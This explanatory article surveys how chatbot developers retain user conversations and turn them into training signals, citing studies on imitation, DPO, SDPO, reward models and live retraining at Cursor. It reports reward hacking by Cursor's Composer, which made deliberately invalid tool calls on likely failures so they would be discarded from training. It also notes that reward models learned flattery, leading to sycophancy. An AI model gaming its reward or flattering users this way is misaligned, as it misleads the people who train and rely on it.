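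A developer can also keep useful conversations beyond a short retention limit by copying them into a separate training set before they expire. OpenAI and xAI both exempt a deleted chat from removal if they have already removed identifying details and unlinked it from the account, so a training copy can remain after the original is deleted. Under a 30-day limit, the developer then only has to choose its examples within a month. Anthropic's 30-day limit removes little training data today because it applies to users who have refused training.

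A developer that stores conversations for five years can wait to choose which ones to train on until it knows more about what its models do badly. If Anthropic found in 2029 that Claude was poor at some kind of debugging, it could look for examples in coding sessions from 2026. A log could be kept for longer than two of the company's development cycles, which last 18 to 24 months each.

Storing logs for longer doesn't change the date when the next training set closes, so corrections don't arrive any sooner. If the developer first uses a chat in its fourth year of storage, the feedback delay is more than three years. Old logs can also contain outdated facts. If NumPy moved its histogram function in 2028, the correction from 2026 would be wrong, and the developer would have to notice this and filter it out.

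### Removing names

Before training, the companies try to remove information that identifies the user. Microsoft says it blurs faces in uploaded images and removes names, phone numbers, postal and email addresses, and account identifiers. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. Anthropic uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. It also leaves out material that Claude fetched from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied it into the chat.

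Some of this must make conversations less useful for training. If a user tells the assistant that it misread row 12 of a spreadsheet in a connected drive, the training copy contains the complaint but not the spreadsheet. Protecting privacy may justify this, but it means that corrections in kept conversations aren't always usable.

### The people who read the chats

In September 2026, Joseph Cox of the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones (*Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox 2026). He had seen internal documents and some of the users' prompts.

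According to Tom's Guide's *Humans may be reading your ChatGPT prompts*, a contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user wanted, and rates four candidate answers from 1 to 7. Contractors mark answers down for flattery, needless emojis, endings designed to keep the user chatting, and claims to human experience, such as "As a chef, I like to…". They can often also see a summary of the user's earlier interactions with ChatGPT, which sometimes includes a location, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*.

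OpenAI replied that contractors don't see usernames and that it first tries to remove personal information with a program called Privacy Filter. It conceded that the filter can miss unusual identifying details, particularly in short conversations. According to International Business Times, OpenAI didn't directly answer when asked whether it had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts, but after publication it pointed to a page on its site stating that people may review content to "improve model performance". OpenAI's page on consumer data does contain those words, with the condition that the user hasn't opted out, but very few people will look there.

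For the histogram user, the contractors' grading criteria matter most. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, they don't grade factual accuracy beyond obvious mistakes. A polite, tidy answer that calls scipy.histogram could get a 6, because the error appears only when someone runs the code. OpenAI may well have other teams that check facts, as Tom's Hardware supposes. One reviewer also said the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves, which would make the scores less consistent from month to month.

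Google's reviewers have the broader task of assessing whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggesting better ones, which Google then uses to improve its models. A reviewer could in principle replace the old function with the new one, but Google doesn't say how many reviewers can recognise an obsolete library call.

Some form of human review is common. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses people to improve its models. Microsoft says that trained experts may read some Copilot conversations, and offers no way to opt out of human review altogether. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) mentions both automated tools and people. After a report on Meta's contractors, the company told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information they see, but that contractors on personalisation projects may see some.

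People can read only a tiny fraction of what users write. If OpenAI had 500 contractors who each read 50 conversations a working day, they would read 125,000 a week, or about one for every 7,200 of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users. The number of contractors and their reading rate are guesses, but even ten times as much reading would leave nearly all conversations unread. If the unread conversations affect the model's weights, they do so through automated methods.

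### Whose corrections are missing

The conversations available for training are a skewed sample of how people use these models. They mostly exclude business and API customers, as well as consumers who opted out. That probably removes many of the people best placed to correct a model's mistakes in professional work, such as engineers working on a company's own software or lawyers at a firm with an enterprise contract.

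Suppose, for example, that 30 of every 100 users are experts, and that 60 per cent of the experts are on business accounts or have opted out, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. The developer can then use the chats of 12 experts and 63 others, so experts make up 30 per cent of the users but 16 per cent of the usable data.

Geography has a similar effect. Microsoft argues that more varied conversations help its models serve regional languages, but it doesn't train on any from South Korea or Vietnam, so it must get most of its Korean and Vietnamese text from other sources. Subject matter is probably skewed too, because people who know about temporary chats are likely to use them to discuss illness, money and family trouble. Developers then get fewer examples of the conversations in which a bad answer can do the most harm.

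Feedback adds data from some users who opted out of training, since a rating can override an opt-out, but it covers only the answers they chose to rate. If a developer knows which groups are underrepresented, it could correct for some of these gaps by giving more weight to data from those groups or by paying specialists to write examples.

### What the companies don't disclose

No developer in the table states how many user conversations went into a given model. The closest figure is Meta's statement that it generally trains models on trillions of tokens, but that total includes public web pages, licensed material and all other training data, so the share from chats is unknown.

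The companies are almost as vague about which stage of training uses the chats. Google's account of reviewers suggesting better answers sounds like post-training, and so does Project Lily, but either company could also use conversations in pre-training. The stage affects the feedback delay because post-training comes closer to a model's release.

Developers also don't publish how much training on user conversations improves their models. Anthropic told users that their data would help future Claude models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning, which is plausible, but it gave no measurements. A developer could measure the effect by training two copies of a model in the same way, one with user conversations and one without, and comparing them on the mistakes that users had corrected. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't have the conversations. In the case of Project Lily, they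 also don't know which model the ratings are for, because the leaked documents don't name it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language account of the investigation.

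## How a conversation becomes a training signal

A stored conversation contains the user's messages and the model's answers, but usually nothing that marks an answer as good or bad. The developer has to judge the answers before it can train a model on the conversation.

The log of the histogram chat contains the request, the code calling scipy.histogram, the user's correction, and a second attempt that uses numpy.histogram. In the formulas below, x is the request, y is an answer, o is the user's follow-up, and π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x.

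The correction is implicit feedback, a judgement the developer infers from what the user does. The user only wanted a working histogram, but the developer can infer from the message that the first answer failed. Rephrasing a request or keeping suggested code is also implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a choice between two answers.

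### How often users react

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.51 per cent of the messages, the user retried with feedback, as in the histogram chat. Another 4.77 per cent repeated a request without adding anything, and only 1.25 per cent expressed praise or satisfaction. The rest were first requests or new ones. Retries with feedback made up 83.15 per cent of user messages after the fifth turn, so people who stay in a conversation that long are mostly trying to get something fixed.

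Users probably give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down less often than they send a follow-up, because only the follow-up can get them a better answer. If users rate one answer in 200, and one answer in 100,000 calls an obsolete function, then ten million answers would contain 100 such errors, and users would rate an average of 0.5 of them. Ratings are therefore of little use for rare mistakes, though they can still show a developer that people dislike long answers.

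### Imitating good answers

The simplest method treats a logged answer as an example to copy. Training lowers

L = −Σ log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<i₎)

where yᵢ is the answer's i-th token and y₍<i₎ is everything before it. This is the cross-entropy error from pre-training, applied only to the answer. In the histogram chat, the developer would discard the first answer and use the second one as the reply to the original request.

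The results depend on which answers the developer keeps. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on all the assistant's answers in a subset of WildChat, both good and bad. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a stronger model compares answers with a reference, fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as those about format, fell from 81.9 to 73.2. This was a sanity check, and the data was especially unsuitable for copying because users expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations and some of the answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is worse than Qwen3-4B at many of these tests.

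Training a model only on answers that users praised can teach it to comply with harmful requests. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots. In both, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many came from people who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did.

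### Comparing two answers

A developer can also train on a pair of answers to the same request, one better (y⁺) and one worse (y⁻). Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the usual method, and its loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds. When training starts, π equals π₀, so the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the numpy answer and halves that of the scipy answer, the loss with β = 0.1 falls to 0.63.

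The loss would fall by the same amount if the numpy answer became half as likely and the scipy answer one-eighth as likely. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two, so both can become less likely while other answers become more likely. Developers often add the imitation loss on the better answer to prevent this.

Most logs contain only one answer to each version of a request, so researchers usually have to create the second answer in each pair. Jin and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the user's follow-up and asked it to rewrite its unsatisfactory answer, then paired the rewrite with the original. They also included a summary of each user's habits and preferences, taken from earlier chats. OpenAI's o3 then compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones on conversations outside the training set. The trained model won 52.0 per cent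 of the comparisons, up from 32.5 per cent before training.

Much of this gain did not depend on what users wrote. A second version, in which Llama wrote new answers without seeing its old answer or the follow-up, reached 46.3 per cent, which accounts for 13.8 of the 19.5 points. Filtering also mattered a great deal. The team discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original and removed low-quality data. In one comparison, training added 23.4 points to the user-based score with these filters and 2.5 without them.

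Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers in the logs with new ones from Llama to avoid training on OpenAI's text, but they kept the users' messages. Some users may therefore appear to complain about a fault that the new answer doesn't have.

### Scoring answers with a reward model

A reward model is a separate model that gives an answer a score, r(x, y). To train one on thumbs, the developer sets z to 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and lowers

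L = −[ z log σ(r(x, y)) + (1 − z) log(1 − σ(r(x, y))) ]

Reinforcement learning then changes the assistant's weights to raise

average r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The second term therefore penalises the model for moving far from its starting probabilities.

A reward model can score answers that nobody rated, so a small number of ratings can influence all of the language model's behaviour. The reward model's mistakes spread in the same way. If users press thumbs-up on tidy code before running it, the reward model learns to score tidy code highly, even when the code contains an error such as a call to scipy.histogram. It can also learn to reward flattery if users do, which contributed to the sycophancy of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

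Users' follow-up messages can replace thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings if a classifier first labels each message as showing satisfaction or dissatisfaction. This gives the developer far more labels, but each label is a guess about what the user meant.

Jin and colleagues tried a different kind of reward for requests with no feedback. Llama generated 64 answers to each request, and an existing reward model scored them using the summary of that user's preferences. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a DPO pair. The trained model scored 77.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, up from 20.9 for the original model, but training with the same reward model and no user summaries gave 77.0. The summaries made more difference on tests with real users' histories, where they raised the win rate for personalisation from 52.7 to 61.0 per cent.

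### The follow-up as a teacher

The methods so far reduce the user's message to a label or use it to write a new answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues keep the original answer and calculate how likely the same model would have been to write each part of it if it had been given the user's next message. They call this method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO).

The model first calculates the probability of each token in its answer as usual. It then reads the request again, this time with the user's follow-up added to the prompt, and calculates the probability of the same tokens. The difference in logarithms is the score for each token:

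Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<i₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<i₎)

Suppose the model gave "scipy" a probability of 0.60 when it wrote the histogram code, and gives it 0.03 after seeing the correction. The score is log(0.03/0.60), or about −3.0, so training makes the token less likely. If "numpy" went from 0.30 to 0.95 at the same point, its score would be about +1.2. Most other tokens, such as those that load the data, would have scores near zero. The developer doesn't have to label anything or generate a new answer.

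In one of the team's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. Given that complaint, the extra words become less likely, but "YES" does not.

The same method can be written as a loss:

L = Σ KL( π(· | x, y₍<i₎) ‖ π̄(· | x, o, y₍<i₎) )

The sum runs over the positions in the answer, and the dot stands for every token the model could write at each position. The bar means training treats the hindsight probabilities as a fixed target during each update. The model without the follow-up is the student, and the model with it is the teacher. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, on average, this loss and the token scores give the same update.

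They also argue that SDPO pursues what the user wants, even though nobody has measured it. Under idealised assumptions about how users reply and how the model interprets them,

log [π(y | x, o) / π(y | x)] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where r is the user's hidden satisfaction with the answer and Z is a normalising term. The prompt has to help for this to hold even roughly. If the model merely estimated which answer came before a complaint, it would favour the bad one, since bad answers cause complaints. SDPO's prompt therefore presents the follow-up as a future message and tells the model: "Use this to guide your answer". The model must be capable enough to do so.

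For the main experiment, the team used WildFeedback, the subset of WildChat on which the imitation check had failed. Its creators kept about 3 per cent of WildChat, choosing conversations with signs of feedback. The team removed those with no follow-up, which left 14,000 conversations and about 50,000 combinations of request, answer and follow-up. They trained four models separately on this data. Each cell in the table gives the score before and after training. Both ArenaHard columns use difficult prompts and a model as judge, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning. For the last row, the team trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead.

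| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, maths and coding | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
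| Qwen3-8B, random chats | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Most of the gains are small, and some, at a few tenths of a point, may be due to chance. The results are still much better than those from imitation training on the same data, which made performance collapse. Even training on random conversations did little harm, probably because irrelevant follow-ups change very little. When a user asked for an email to a teammate and then asked what 27 times 4 was, the token scores for the email were close to zero.

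SDPO cannot distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour, as Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge. A user who wrongly insists that numpy.histogram has been removed would also shift the weights, unless the model had enough evidence against the claim.

### One message, several wishes

A follow-up often contains more than a correction. The histogram user might write, "That function is gone. Make the bars green, and what's a good name for a cat?" The correction about the function should probably change the histograms the model makes for everyone, the request for green bars should change only this one, and the question about the cat shouldn't change any.

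In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) have the model split each message into parts and sort them into three groups. A part is a "Fix" if every fully valid answer to the original request must satisfy it, a "Spec" if some valid answers satisfy it and others don't, and "Null" if it is vague, unrelated or in conflict with the request. A Fix and a Spec can be hard to tell apart. For example, avoiding a function that no longer exists is a Fix, but using numpy.histogram may be a Spec, because another library could also draw the chart.

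The method then trains two LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that the developer can train while leaving the original model unchanged. The first learns from the Fixes with a form of SDPO. At each token it lowers

KL(G ‖ H) + λ KL(G ‖ B)

where G is the adapted model's set of probabilities, H is the original model's with the Fixes in view, and B is the original model's without them. The second term stops the adapter from changing things that the user never mentioned. The other adapter learns from the Specs. It reads the request and the draft answer, and either approves the draft or suggests a revision. It changed fewer than 20 per cent of the answers in every test.

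In real conversations from the WildFB dataset, Qwen3-8B classed 19.4 per cent of the parts of users' follow-up messages as Fixes, 42.9 per cent as Specs and 37.7 per cent as Null. If this is roughly right, only the Fixes, about a fifth of what users write in follow-ups, should change a model's default behaviour. However, Qwen3-8B may have misclassified many cases.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, sort user logs by risk instead. Their system, UNO, turns a complaint into short rules. If a user says that a news report about an academic paper is too technical and ignores its social impact, the rules are to write in plain language and emphasise real-world effects. The model rewrites its answer to follow the rules, and the original and the rewrite form a preference pair. UNO also groups similar requests and measures the "cognitive gap",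 which is how far the users' rules are from the rules the model would have guessed by itself.

Wang and colleagues reason using Bayes' rule. Suppose half of the logs are good and half are noise, and that good logs are nine times as likely as noise to have a small gap. Only one in ten of the small-gap logs would then be noise. At large gaps, they assume that good and bad logs look alike to the model, so half would still be noise. UNO trains directly on the small-gap groups, using DPO plus the imitation loss, and keeps the result only if a judge model prefers the new answers. For the other groups, it trains a critic to predict users' complaints so that the original model can revise its draft.

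The histogram correction would probably have a large gap, because the function's removal wasn't part of what the model had learned. Wang and colleagues use the term "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma" for this problem, in which a fact the model has never seen looks much like a user's mistake. UNO's critic could still learn to suggest numpy.histogram, but using the critic means generating more text. Across all requests, UNO took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as the original model.

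Both teams tested their methods on MemoryBench, which uses simulated users to produce feedback and then gives the model new requests. The table averages the scores for MemoryBench's four groups of tasks. The two teams' scores are on different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Training method | Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Wang and colleagues, phi-4 | Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Li and colleagues, Ministral3-14B |
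|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 60.6 | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Imitation | 64.0 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| DPO | 63.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| SDPO | Not tested | Not tested | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| The team's own method | 66.9 | 63.6 | 55.9 | 53.2 |

In all four columns, the models scored slightly or clearly lower after imitation or DPO than with no further training. SDPO helped Qwen3-8B a little but hurt Ministral3-14B, so the gains its inventors reported may not carry over to other kinds of task. The researchers who ran these comparisons were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned the alternatives as carefully as their own. Jin and colleagues got much better results from DPO using strict reward-model filtering and a weaker starting model.

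Real feedback also helped less than simulated feedback. After training on WildFB, Ministral3-14B gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0. On held-out requests from the same real users' conversations, its win rate over the original answers rose by only 1.1 points.

### How noisy the feedback is

Li and colleagues suggest that results may be weaker with real users because their follow-ups contain less usable feedback. They had a model check whether the first follow-up in each task was relevant, specific and actionable, and whether it pointed to a problem. Simulated users met all four conditions in 97.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 50.4 per cent for real users. Matching the two sets by type of task hardly changed the gap. Results from simulated users are therefore likely to be too optimistic.

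Even people don't always agree on what counts as feedback. Liu and colleagues labelled every follow-up in 109 conversations, and two of them labelled about half independently. Their agreement on the exact type of feedback was 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On the simpler question of whether a message was positive, negative or neither, it was 0.74.

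GPT-4o mini did much worse. With an improved prompt, it found only 35.9 per cent of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 61.1 per cent of its flags were correct. A current model would very likely do better, but some messages are ambiguous to any reader. If a user asks for a histogram and then writes "now with 20 bins", the first answer may have been wrong, or the user may have had a new idea after seeing it.

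Liu and colleagues also tested whether a correction that suits one user makes an answer better in general. A stronger model wrote two new answers to requests in LMSYS that had led to complaints, one using the complaint and one from scratch. A reward model rated the answer that used the complaint higher in 48 per cent of cases when it was given the complaint, and in 19 per cent when it was given only the original request. Much of what the users asked for evidently made little sense given their first message alone. For example, a user who asks for a poem may later ask for it in French, but a French poem would be a worse answer for most people who ask for a poem.

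Using the complaints in training improved performance on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written by researchers, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex.

### When repeated learning decays

A developer who keeps learning from users must also consider the effects of later updates. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied this by retraining small models every night, in 127 runs that lasted up to a year. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Kongsilp varied the judge that chose which attempts were worth training on.

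Most of the runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the model initially scored about 13 out of 100. When the training signal came from the true outcome, the score reached about 63 by day 14, and a single year-long run scored 61 on day 365. When the model judged its own work and could read the user's reaction, its score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. Nearly all the model learned was to complete a purchase, so the drop means it stopped buying things.

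Kongsilp then gave the job to a separate classifier that read only the request and the user's reaction, and that stayed fixed during the run. One version mistook polite farewells for success. When the model failed to buy a pair of loafers, the user thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the classifier gave the attempt the top score. Three of the five runs with this classifier trained on such failures on the first night and dropped to between 0 and 3 the next day.

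A later version of the classifier first checked whether the message gave a clear verdict on the result. In a test on recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0 per cent of messages in which users gave up or complained politely as successes, down from 15.8 per cent. Four of the five runs using this version scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, but their scores fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most a tenth of the attempts they learned from were failures. These runs had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the models that learned from the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether the shortage caused the decline, because an earlier classifier produced even fewer lessons and most of the runs using it kept their gains for two weeks.

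Reading conversations carefully can't help if users don't know whether the work succeeded. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see the company's database and often thanked the model for tasks it had not done. Four-fifths of the conversations the classifier accepted were failures. The share of test tasks completed by the larger of the two models fell from 23 per cent to 4 per cent in 30 days. Learning only from verified successes also lowered its score, to 13 per cent, possibly because most of the successes came from airline bookings and its other skills got worse.

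The user who asked for a histogram can see an error message, so that correction is fairly safe to learn from. A user who asks for a summary of a contract and says thanks may never find out what the summary left out, so the thanks is a less reliable signal.

These runs used models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots, and larger models may be harder to damage with a few bad training examples. Each update also went into use without a test that could block it. The paper is a single-author preprint funded by Kongsilp's company. Kleine Buening and colleagues saw no comparable decline when they updated Qwen3-8B over 1,500 simulated interactions, which would take 50 days at Kongsilp's pace. This may be because their simulated users reacted to qualities visible in the answer itself.

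### Old logs and newer models

Training data is on-policy when it comes from the model version the developer is training, and off-policy when it comes from another version. Deployment logs are almost always off-policy by the time a developer uses them. In the earlier example of overlapping versions, complaints about the version released on day 90 could first affect the release on day 202, two releases later.

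By then the model has changed. If the old version called scipy.histogram in 60 per cent of its histogram answers and the version in training does so in 5 per cent, the old logs show this mistake twelve times as often as the new version makes it. They also contain none of the mistakes that only the new version makes. The mismatch should grow with the feedback delay, because a longer delay gives the developer more time to change the model, although a small update could leave the model almost unchanged.

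Statisticians have a standard correction, which is to multiply the weight of each logged answer by

π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

For the scipy answers this would be about 0.05/0.60, or one-twelfth. But the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new model makes each token of a 500-token answer 2 per cent more likely, the answer's weight is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000, and a few answers dominate the training. The correction also requires the old model's probabilities, which a developer can recalculate from a saved checkpoint but outside researchers can't for the GPT models behind WildChat. Kleine Buening and colleagues left the correction out and acknowledged that this biases their method.

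Old logs affect each method differently. Imitation pulls the new model back towards the old one's answers, which is a serious problem if the new one is better. DPO starts with the same loss of 0.69 for every pair, even if the model already strongly prefers the better answer, so it may train the model to fix mistakes it no longer makes. SDPO recalculates both sets of probabilities with the current model, so if "scipy" is already unlikely before the model sees the correction, there is little left to learn. But the user was replying to an answer that the current model might never have written.

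Newer logs also have a drawback. Wang and colleagues point out that an improved model draws fewer complaints than a weaker one and so produces less training data, although those complaints are usually more informative.

Most of these results come from fixed sets of logs. Liu and colleagues used only old conversations, and Jin and colleagues added some simulated maths dialogues to theirs. Jin and colleagues call part of their training "online" because the model wrote new answers during training, but no users replied to them. Kleine Buening and colleagues took their main results from old logs and used simulated users for the live part. Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues also trained on fixed logs, then collected one more batch of feedback on the updated model from simulated users and trained it again. The second round improved most or all of the results in both studies.

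Only Kongsilp ran a live loop for weeks or months, and the users in that study were also simulated. The coding company Cursor releases retrained models to real users and learns from what they say next, but none of the six studies did this.

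## Systems retrained within hours or days

Most developers take months to turn conversations into a new release, but faster retraining is technically possible. Anthropic retrained an experimental assistant about once a week in 2022. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has since retrained two of its models on a cycle of a few hours, using its customers' reactions as the training signal.

### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

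*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's work with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to chat with the models and pick the more helpful of two replies at each step. The team trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train the assistant. Crowdworkers then chatted with the new assistant, and the team added their choices to the earlier data for the next round. Each week, the team trained a fresh model instead of updating the previous one.

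The weekly rounds were meant to produce better data. A reward model trained mostly on mediocre replies is bad at distinguishing good replies from very good ones. An improved assistant writes more of both, so people can compare them.

To check that this worked, the team trained two assistants with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One learned only from the original data, and the other from an equal mixture of original data, data from the weekly models, and data from an intermediate method in which the reward model picked the best of several replies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. This is good evidence for collecting comparisons from improved models, but the team didn't test other schedules, so monthly rounds might have worked about as well.

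Meta's Llama 2 team also retrained roughly every week, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Both companies gave their weekly models to crowdworkers, so neither had to make each one reliable enough for the public.

### BlenderBot 3, which learned in batches

Meta released a chatbot to the public in August 2022 with the stated aim of learning from its users. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an agent that "continually learns", but a footnote explains that training happens in large batches and "the model is not updated online". Adults in the United States could chat with it on a website, press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and give a reason for a thumbs-down.

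The update, BlenderBot 3x, came in June 2023. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that it was trained on conversations from 5 August to 17 November 2022, so at release the newest were more than six months old and the oldest about ten. Crowdworkers judged 94.4 per cent of the new model's replies good, compared with 85.3 per cent for the old one.

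The team had to sort the conversations before it could learn from them. About 30 per cent of participants sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the bot. Ordinary users were not always reliable judges either. Crowdworkers thought 53 per cent of the replies users had flagged as nonsensical were fine. Shuster and colleagues had already tested filters for this problem. When half the users were trolls, a model trained in the usual way made errors 31 per cent of the time. The best filter, which considered each user's whole record as well as single messages, reduced that to 12 per cent.

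Researchers take months to invent such filters, but running one takes far less time. The long wait for BlenderBot 3x probably had more to do with the pace of a research project than with how fast Meta could have retrained the model.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next whenever they type a character or move the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. If the model's confidence in a prediction is high enough, the editor shows it, and the programmer can accept it by pressing Tab.

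Bad suggestions distract people, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. GitHub's rival product, Copilot, used a separate small program to estimate whether the user would accept a suggestion, and hid those with a score below 15 per cent. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) says Cursor preferred to change the model itself because a separate filter would make little use of the information Tab already has about the code.

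They illustrate the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25 per cent. If users would accept 20 out of 100 suggestions of a given kind, showing them all gives a total reward of 15 − 20 = −5, so the model gets a higher reward by showing none of them. If users would accept 40, showing them all gives 30 − 15 = 15. The actual reward also depends on the length of a suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

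Training then adjusts the weights in the direction

∇J = average of r(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)

where s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model did, r is the reward and J is the average reward. An accepted suggestion becomes more likely in similar situations and a rejected one less likely. The formula is exact only for on-policy data, so after each update Cursor needs reactions to the new version. This is why it releases checkpoints so often. Rolling out a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, 25 to 33 million arrive in that time, although Tab shows no suggestion for many of them.

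The accept or reject signal is easy to record because nobody has to interpret what the user meant. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Tab's loop. The imitation counts a suggestion as rejected if the user edits something else or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds.

Cursor released the resulting model in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, and programmers mostly gained fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54.

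These are Cursor's own figures, and acceptance is an imperfect measure of usefulness. GitHub originally trained Copilot to maximise its acceptance rate, then found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a switch to several measures, including how many accepted characters stay in the code. Cursor's allowance for length may prevent the same problem, but Cursor doesn't report how much of the accepted code people kept.

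### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a model that carries out requests by reading files, running commands and editing code, often over many steps. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described its live training in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

A cycle starts with software in the editor that records how users respond to Composer's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint and converts the responses into rewards. It uses these rewards to adjust the weights, producing a new checkpoint. It then runs tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to catch anything that has become significantly worse. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint to users of Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

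The whole cycle takes about five hours, so a reaction that Cursor collects can affect the weights users get later the same day. The average feedback delay calculated earlier for a company on OpenAI's release schedule was 118 days, more than 500 times as long.

Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. After live training, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3 per cent. If these are relative changes, 80 lasting edits out of every 100 would rise to about 82, and 10 dissatisfied follow-ups per 100 messages would fall to about 9.7.

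Those improvements are small, but they might add up if a company can make one every few days. Their significance is hard to judge because Cursor didn't publish starting rates, the number of users or a margin of error, and nobody outside the company has checked the result. The measures may also be close to what the training rewarded, since part of Composer's reward came from its edits. A model can improve on such measures without improving as much at things the company didn't measure, such as keeping code easy to maintain.

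### How Composer gamed its reward

Jackson and colleagues describe two ways in which Composer learned to raise its score during live training without doing better work.

One case involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to open files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid call, so those examples could never earn a bad reward. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

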